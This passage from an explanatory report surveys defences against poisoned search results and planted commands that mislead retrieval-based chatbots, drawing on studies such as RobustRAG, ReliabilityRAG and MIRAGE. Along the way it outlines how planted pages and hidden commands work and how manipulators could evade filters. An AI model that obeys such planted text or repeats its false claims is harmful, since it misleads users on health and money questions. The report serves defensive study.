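To see how this affects the filter, the researchers took 300 snippets with planted text at the end and 300 ordinary ones of similar length. They scored both sets with perplexity and two related measures. One uses how highly the model ranked each actual word among its guesses, and the other, called Binoculars, compares the predictions of two models.

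| Measure | Ordinary snippets, mean | Snippets with planted text, mean | Pairs in which the planted one scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.51 | 3.29 | 67.5% |
| Word rank | 1.88 | 1.78 | 61.5% |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 65.0% |

The snippets with planted text had lower average scores on all three measures. A filter that discards unpredictable text would therefore remove more of the honest posts than of the planted ones.

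Reversing the filter to discard text that is too smooth would not help much, as the last column shows. It gives the chance that a random planted snippet scores lower than a random ordinary one, which would be 50 percent for a useless measure. If the perplexity scores follow a bell curve, their spread implies that a threshold low enough to catch half of the planted snippets would also discard roughly 31 percent of the ordinary ones. Most of those would come from people who write clearly or who had used a chatbot to tidy up a post. A manipulator could also evade the filter by writing less tidily.

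All three measures used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and newer detectors may separate the two groups better. But a detector of this kind can at best identify machine-written text, and machines now write many honest posts too. It would not have flagged the hot dog page, which a professional reporter wrote in ordinary prose.

### Lists of approved sources

An approved list limits a chatbot to the sites named on it. This keeps out forums and personal websites that nobody thought to put on a blocklist. Anthropic already lets operators restrict Claude's searches this way. For health questions, an operator might allow drug regulators, national health services, major hospitals and medical journals. For financial questions, it might allow regulators' registers, central banks and companies' official filings.

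This would have protected the parent who asked about Ulvexa. None of the seller's pages would be on the list, so the search would return nothing, and the chatbot could report that no medical authority had written about the product. The lack of results is useful evidence, as long as the chatbot reports it instead of guessing.

The same list would help little with the 460 supplement questions that Zhang and colleagues collected from Reddit, most of which concerned substances without regulatory approval. A chatbot limited to official sources could say that a compound is unapproved and little studied. People on those forums often know this already and want to hear what happened to others who took the compound, so some would turn to a chatbot without such limits.

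Official financial registers can show whether an investment adviser has a licence and sometimes whether a regulator has penalised the firm, but they do not cover what most people ask, such as which gold dealer is best. A chatbot that relied on them would have to answer the question about gold retirement accounts with fees, risks and legal status instead of a ranking. That answer would probably serve the user better, but companies that earn money from recommendations have a reason not to offer it.

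Approved sites can carry false material too. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published an article that treated bixonimania as a real disease, and the scammers put some of their false telephone numbers on university and government websites. A list that approves a university's entire website also approves its student pages and neglected message boards, so approving particular sections would be safer. Someone also has to maintain the list, and in doing so decides which medical opinions reach the model.

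An approved list also works only for a chatbot with a limited purpose, or one that can recognise when a question is about health or money. A question about liver pills may look like an ordinary shopping question. The hot dog question really was trivial, so a general chatbot would have searched the whole web and found Germain's page.

### Accounts instead of articles

Tang and colleagues argue that platforms should examine the accounts that publish articles, because no single article reveals the operation. They recommend looking for the signs of coordination they used to map the network, such as copied titles and same-day posting, and for accounts that have no audience but whose names imitate news outlets.

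Some of these patterns are very unlikely to be accidental. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that had at least five titles in common. The second account typically published a shared title 32 minutes after the first. If the copies had appeared at random times during the same client's promotion, the typical gap would have been 282 days.

Promotional publishing is also concentrated enough for people to review part of it by hand. The 116 high-volume accounts, 5.8 percent of those analysed, had published 27.5 percent of the promotional articles. Most of these accounts were on Baijiahao, the platform that Baidu's assistant often cites. Of the 453 accounts that had written for the clients in the first test, only 17 had an article cited by any assistant. A company that runs both a platform and an assistant could start by reviewing the accounts its assistant cites.

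The signs are too weak to justify closing accounts automatically. The researchers checked the rule on only a few ordinary accounts, and it wrongly flagged most of them. The share of such accounts it would correctly clear could be anywhere from 8 to 64 percent. It also flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored articles. A platform could instead use the rule to choose accounts for human review, or to give their articles less weight in search. Either would do less damage than closing accounts when the rule is wrong.

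Tang and colleagues also advise developers of assistants to merge copies before the model writes its answer, so that pages from one source count as one piece of evidence. This matters because models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues gave a repeated claim more weight even when both copies came from the same user. Matching titles would not be enough, because only 14 percent of the promotional articles that the researchers compared had a nearly identical title on another account. The rest would require comparing the articles' contents or the accounts behind them, and an assistant's developer usually cannot see who runs an account on someone else's platform.

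The researchers expect these signs to last because the network changed its titles after the television broadcast while the coordination continued. But the broadcast had exposed ranked lists, not posting times, and the vendors had no reason yet to change their timing. If platforms began to act on coordination, a vendor could give each client separate accounts, spread the articles over several weeks and have a model rewrite every copy. Those steps would raise the vendor's costs, which would be some help against a business that publishes hundreds of thousands of articles. Looking for coordination would not stop someone like Germain, who published a single page under his own name.

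## Can the model be made to resist false text that reaches it?

Once a planted page is in the context, the developer can still change how the model uses it. The system can compare the pages before it answers, give some of them less weight, decline to answer when there is little evidence, or attach a warning. Most of these measures work well when honest pages are also in the context, but far fewer of them help in a data void, where there are no honest pages.

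### Answering from each page separately

An ordinary chatbot reads all the retrieved pages together, so a single false page can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each page, or each small group of pages, separately. The system then combines these answers while limiting how much each one can contribute.

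Suppose someone asks for the name of the world's highest mountain, and one of the five pages the search returns is a planted page that says Mount Fuji. The model answers once from each page, and Everest wins by four votes to one because the planted page counts for only one vote, however persuasive it is.

Counting the votes is difficult because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops those that appear in only a few answers. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without rereading the pages. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each group of pages separately. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so one group of pages can change a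 word's total by at most 1.

This limit allowed Xiang and colleagues to prove that some answers were safe. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG got 71 percent right without an attack, compared with 69 percent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 percent of the questions, they proved that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a fixed number of the pages, usually one in ten. Simulated attacks succeeded about 10 percent of the time, down from over 90 percent.

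Some of those attacks used commands instead of false statements. Separating the pages helps against both, because a command to ignore all other sources can affect only the answer from its own page.

Reducing pages to keywords loses a lot of information, which matters most for long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the separate answers only to choose which pages to keep. With ten pages, the model writes a short answer from each, and a smaller program checks all 45 pairs of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages. The model reads the chosen pages in full and writes the final answer.

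The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results when one of ten pages contained a command. The news scores are percentages of correct answers, and the biography scores are grades out of 100 from another language model.

| Method | News, no attack | News, top page attacked | News, tenth page attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, top page attacked | Biographies, tenth page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
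| Ordinary retrieval | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by about one point on each task, while RobustRAG lowered them by six points on the news questions and 20 on the biographies. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for pages with false statements.

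Both methods need an extra model call for every page or group of pages. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid this by working with numerical representations of the pages. Their system forms combinations of n pages out of the K it has retrieved, and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. If ε of the pages are false, the method requires that most combinations contain none of them:

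C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n pages from K. Ten pages make 45 pairs. If two of the pages are false, 28 pairs are still clean, which is a majority, but if three are false, only 21 are. In one test with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system got 71 percent of the answers right and the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues designed the system to resist false text, not commands.

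### What the guarantees assume

All these proofs require honest pages to outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that otherwise even a person could not answer correctly from the pages alone.

The proof for ReliabilityRAG assumes that an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the program that looks for contradictions rarely makes mistakes. With two planted pages out of ten, the proof requires that the program wrongly report a contradiction between two honest pages no more than about 6 percent of the time. The program the team used scored 91 percent on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately hard one. The proof also applies only when there are enough pages, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof for a chatbot that reads ten pages.

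Suppose the parent's search for Ulvexa returns five pages, one from the seller and four about other supplements. Given any one of those four alone, the model can only answer that it doesn't know. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues removed such answers before looking for contradictions, so that irrelevant pages would not affect the result. That is usually sensible, but here it leaves only the answer from the seller's page, which is accepted because nothing contradicts it. Guerra and colleagues make the same point about data voids, topics with few independent sources to compare. A planted command could succeed in the same way.

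### Giving some sources more weight

The first version of ReliabilityRAG uses search rank only to break ties, but a second version, for 50 pages, relies on it more. It draws small groups of pages at random, and each page is 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. With GPT-4o-mini, it got 77 percent of the news questions right when the lowest-ranked page contained a command, but 69 percent when the top page did. Trusting the ranking helps if the search engine has put the planted page near the bottom, but in a data void the planted page may be the top result.

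Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tried sorting pages by who can publish on the site. They had collected ten search results, mostly Chinese, for each of 225 shopping questions, and replaced the main brand in the top three results with one that does not exist. The 12 models they tested recommended the fake brand in 13 to 74 percent of their answers. The rate was highest for restaurants, at 82 percent on average, and reached 60 percent for supplements.

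A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27 percent of the time when it was listed first, but it fooled models only 1 to 4 percent of the time in any lower position. The first result came from a site open to public contributions in 52 percent of searches, about twice the share at any other rank.

Luo and Chen therefore put professionally edited sites first, commercial sites next and user-generated content last. On six models with publicly available weights, the rate of fake recommendations fell from 50.4 to 42.1 percent. Unlike blocking user-generated sites, this lost no genuine recommendations, because the models still received every page.

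The improvement is small, and the sorting rule is crude. Any unrecognised site is classed as commercial, which would probably have put Germain's personal website in the middle group. A finer rule would require judging each site, which is hard for models. *The Synthetic Web*, a 2026 benchmark of artificial websites, left out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot tests had trouble telling them from good and bad ones. Many company blogs and trade sites are probably of medium credibility.

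### Requiring independent confirmation

A vote works best when there is one right answer. A comment recommending the fictitious restaurant Sol Azteca does not contradict a page recommending Suerte, a real one, because Austin can have two good Mexican restaurants. A program that looks only for contradictions may therefore keep both. The system could instead recommend only restaurants that several pages name.

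Luo and Chen tested such a rule, keeping a brand only if at least four of the ten pages named it. The rule caught the fake brand 90 percent of the time but discarded 63 percent of the genuine recommendations on average. They had altered only three pages per question, so a manipulator with a fourth page in the results might have evaded it.

Another defence kept only brands that the model could have named without searching. It caught 95 percent of the fakes but discarded 68 percent of the genuine recommendations. It also defeats much of the purpose of searching, since a model can't name a restaurant that opened after its training.

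The system that Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *MIRAGE* loses much less. It splits the pages into sentences and checks whether sentences from different pages support or contradict one another. Each sentence, or claim, gets a score:

score = log(1 + number of supporting claims) + α × trust in the site + β × search score

The weights α and β make agreement between sources matter most. The system also searches for evidence against the leading claims and removes claims that conflict with the rest. If too many contradictions remain, or too few websites support the claims that are left, it ignores the search results and instructs the model to answer from memory and be open about uncertainty.

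Eletter and colleagues tested this on questions that call for long answers, using a factual accuracy score out of 100.

| Retrieved pages | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | GPT-4o-mini, MIRAGE | GPT-5-mini, ordinary | GPT-5-mini, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 85.3 | 87.6 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Half falsified | 53.9 | 83.4 | 54.4 | 80.5 |
| All falsified | 39.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 | 73.7 |

Without any retrieval, the two models scored 75.9 and 70.3. The good results in the last row therefore come mainly from ignoring the search, which the system did for every question whose pages were all false. It also did so for 12.8 percent of the questions whose pages were all accurate. Average accuracy did not suffer, but a model can answer most of the test questions reasonably well from memory. Ignoring accurate pages would do more harm on questions about that morning's news.

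The researchers' method of making the false pages also favoured the defence. A language model altered each page separately, so the false pages tended to contradict one another, while a seller's pages would all make the same claims. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that a falsehood repeated across sources may look trustworthy. They also tested only false text, not commands, though the defence might discard a command because other pages would probably not support it.

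Requiring several websites would still help against the simplest data voids. If every page about Ulvexa were on the seller's own site, the system would discard them all, and the model would have to answer that it had no information about the product. Removing this requirement lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on entirely false pages from 78.0 to 57.3. But the system counts web addresses rather than owners, so a seller can get around it by registering several addresses. Copied articles like the Chinese promotion network's would also count as confirmation.

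### Telling the model to be careful

In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, a one-line caution greatly reduced the number of invented medical details that models accepted. Luo and Chen tried a similar instruction against planted pages, telling models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources, but fake recommendations rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points. They fell by about 3 points on the six models with public weights but rose by 24 on the six closed models, including a rise of 44 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

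Luo and Chen think the instruction makes a model examine a name it would otherwise have ignored. The fake brand also appeared on three of the ten pages, which may have contributed because a model checking whether the pages agreed would have found some that did. Part of the increase might not be real, because any answer that named the brand counted as a recommendation. In the main test, almost all such answers did recommend it, but a model told to be sceptical may name an unfamiliar brand to warn the user about it.

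More reasoning did not reliably help either. Two small models recommended the fake brand more often with reasoning switched on, by 18 and 9 points. But when a model detected the brand and rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it recommended it. A little reasoning seems to draw the model's attention to the planted name without being enough to find the problem.

### Declining to answer

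A chatbot could refuse to answer when its evidence is poor. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three small models under conditions close to a data void. In one condition, none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer. In another, one passage gave a false answer and the other four gave none. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn was changed to name Anne Archer instead.

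The models had instructions to decline if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3 percent of the questions. With one false passage, they answered 41.6 percent. Of those answers, 63 percent repeated the planted name and 3 percent were correct. The instruction applies only when there is too little information to answer, and a false passage supplies enough.

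Setiawan then had the models answer each question a second time from memory and decline if the two answers differed. This reduced the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3 percent, but also made them discard many correct answers. It would not have protected the parent who asked about Ulvexa, because no model has any memory of Ulvexa. When a model has no confident answer from memory, the method keeps the answer from the retrieved passages.

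Training may work better than instructions. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's own knowledge and the retrieved text as separate bodies of evidence and measures how far they conflict. It reports a better balance between answering and declining than earlier methods achieved. This approach, too, probably helps most when the model already knows something about the subject. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses training examples that label the quality of each source, then teaches the model to compare the documents and either answer or explain why it can't. It found that models can learn to refuse selectively. Judging source quality is closer to what a data void requires, since the model could reject the seller's page on that ground alone.

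Current models are not good at deciding when to decline to answer. *MARO*, a 2026 study of question answering on Korean policy reports, summarises earlier research as showing that models that answer from documents are often overconfident or too cautious. Adding web search can also make a model less likely to decline a question that has no answer.

### Warnings and checks on the finished text

A chatbot can also answer but warn the user that the evidence is weak. In the field test by Guerra and colleagues, only 26.8 percent of the answers that used or cited a planted page gave such a warning, although each page was the only source for its claim. Warnings were more common after sceptical questions (18 of 44 answers) than after neutral ones (8 of 50), but most answers to sceptical questions still had none.

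Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that generic warnings offer limited protection, partly because people get used to them. They recommend flagging claims with little support. The warning "Everything here comes from one website" would give the parent more information than "not yet confirmed", and the software could add it by counting the websites, without relying on the model's judgement. The same warning would appear if a local newspaper were the only source for a mayor's resignation, but the reader would lose nothing by knowing that.

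Checking the finished text for signs of manipulation is harder. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean one, which the same agent had written for the same question without planted text. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.89 for the three agents. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic were less alike, scoring 0.72 to 0.80, so a check that flagged unusual reports would have flagged clean ones first.

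The clean pairs scored lower partly because they answered different questions on the topic. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer comparison. Either way, the main reason for the failure is that the planted text adds or changes only a small part of the report, and the agent writes that part in its own style. In practice, a developer would also have no clean report to compare against.

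A more promising check would look up each name in the report. A search for Sol Azteca would find no address or reviews, but a search for Ulvexa would find the seller's pages again. MIRAGE does something similar before it writes, by searching for evidence against the leading claims. Removing that step lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 83.4 to 71.0 when half the pages were falsified.

### What users can do

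The simplest precaution is to open the source. The evidence that this helps comes from individual cases, not controlled tests, but some are clear. The bixonimania papers stated that their patients were invented, and anyone who opened Germain's page would have seen that the champion had written the ranking himself. The seller's page about Ulvexa would probably have a button for buying it. Opening the page is less useful against commands, because most of those Khodayari found were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

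Counting independent sources also helps. The filter that required four pages caught 90 percent of the fake brands. A person can apply the idea less wastefully by treating a restaurant that only one page mentions as unconfirmed instead of discarding it. The number of links is a poor measure of independent support because several pages may come from one source. Pages that share phrases, or that all lead to the same shop, should count as one source.

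Users should also avoid repeating a promoter's vocabulary. Guerra and colleagues found that repeating it made the planted page more likely to appear in the answers of all three chatbots they tested, and they advise keeping questions short and sceptical.

They did not test questions that leave out the promoted term, but there is good reason to expect this to help. A parent could describe the child's problem and ask what doctors recommend for it, without naming Ulvexa. If the answer draws on medical sources and never mentions Ulvexa, that suggests doctors don't commonly recommend it, which the seller's pages would not have told the parent.
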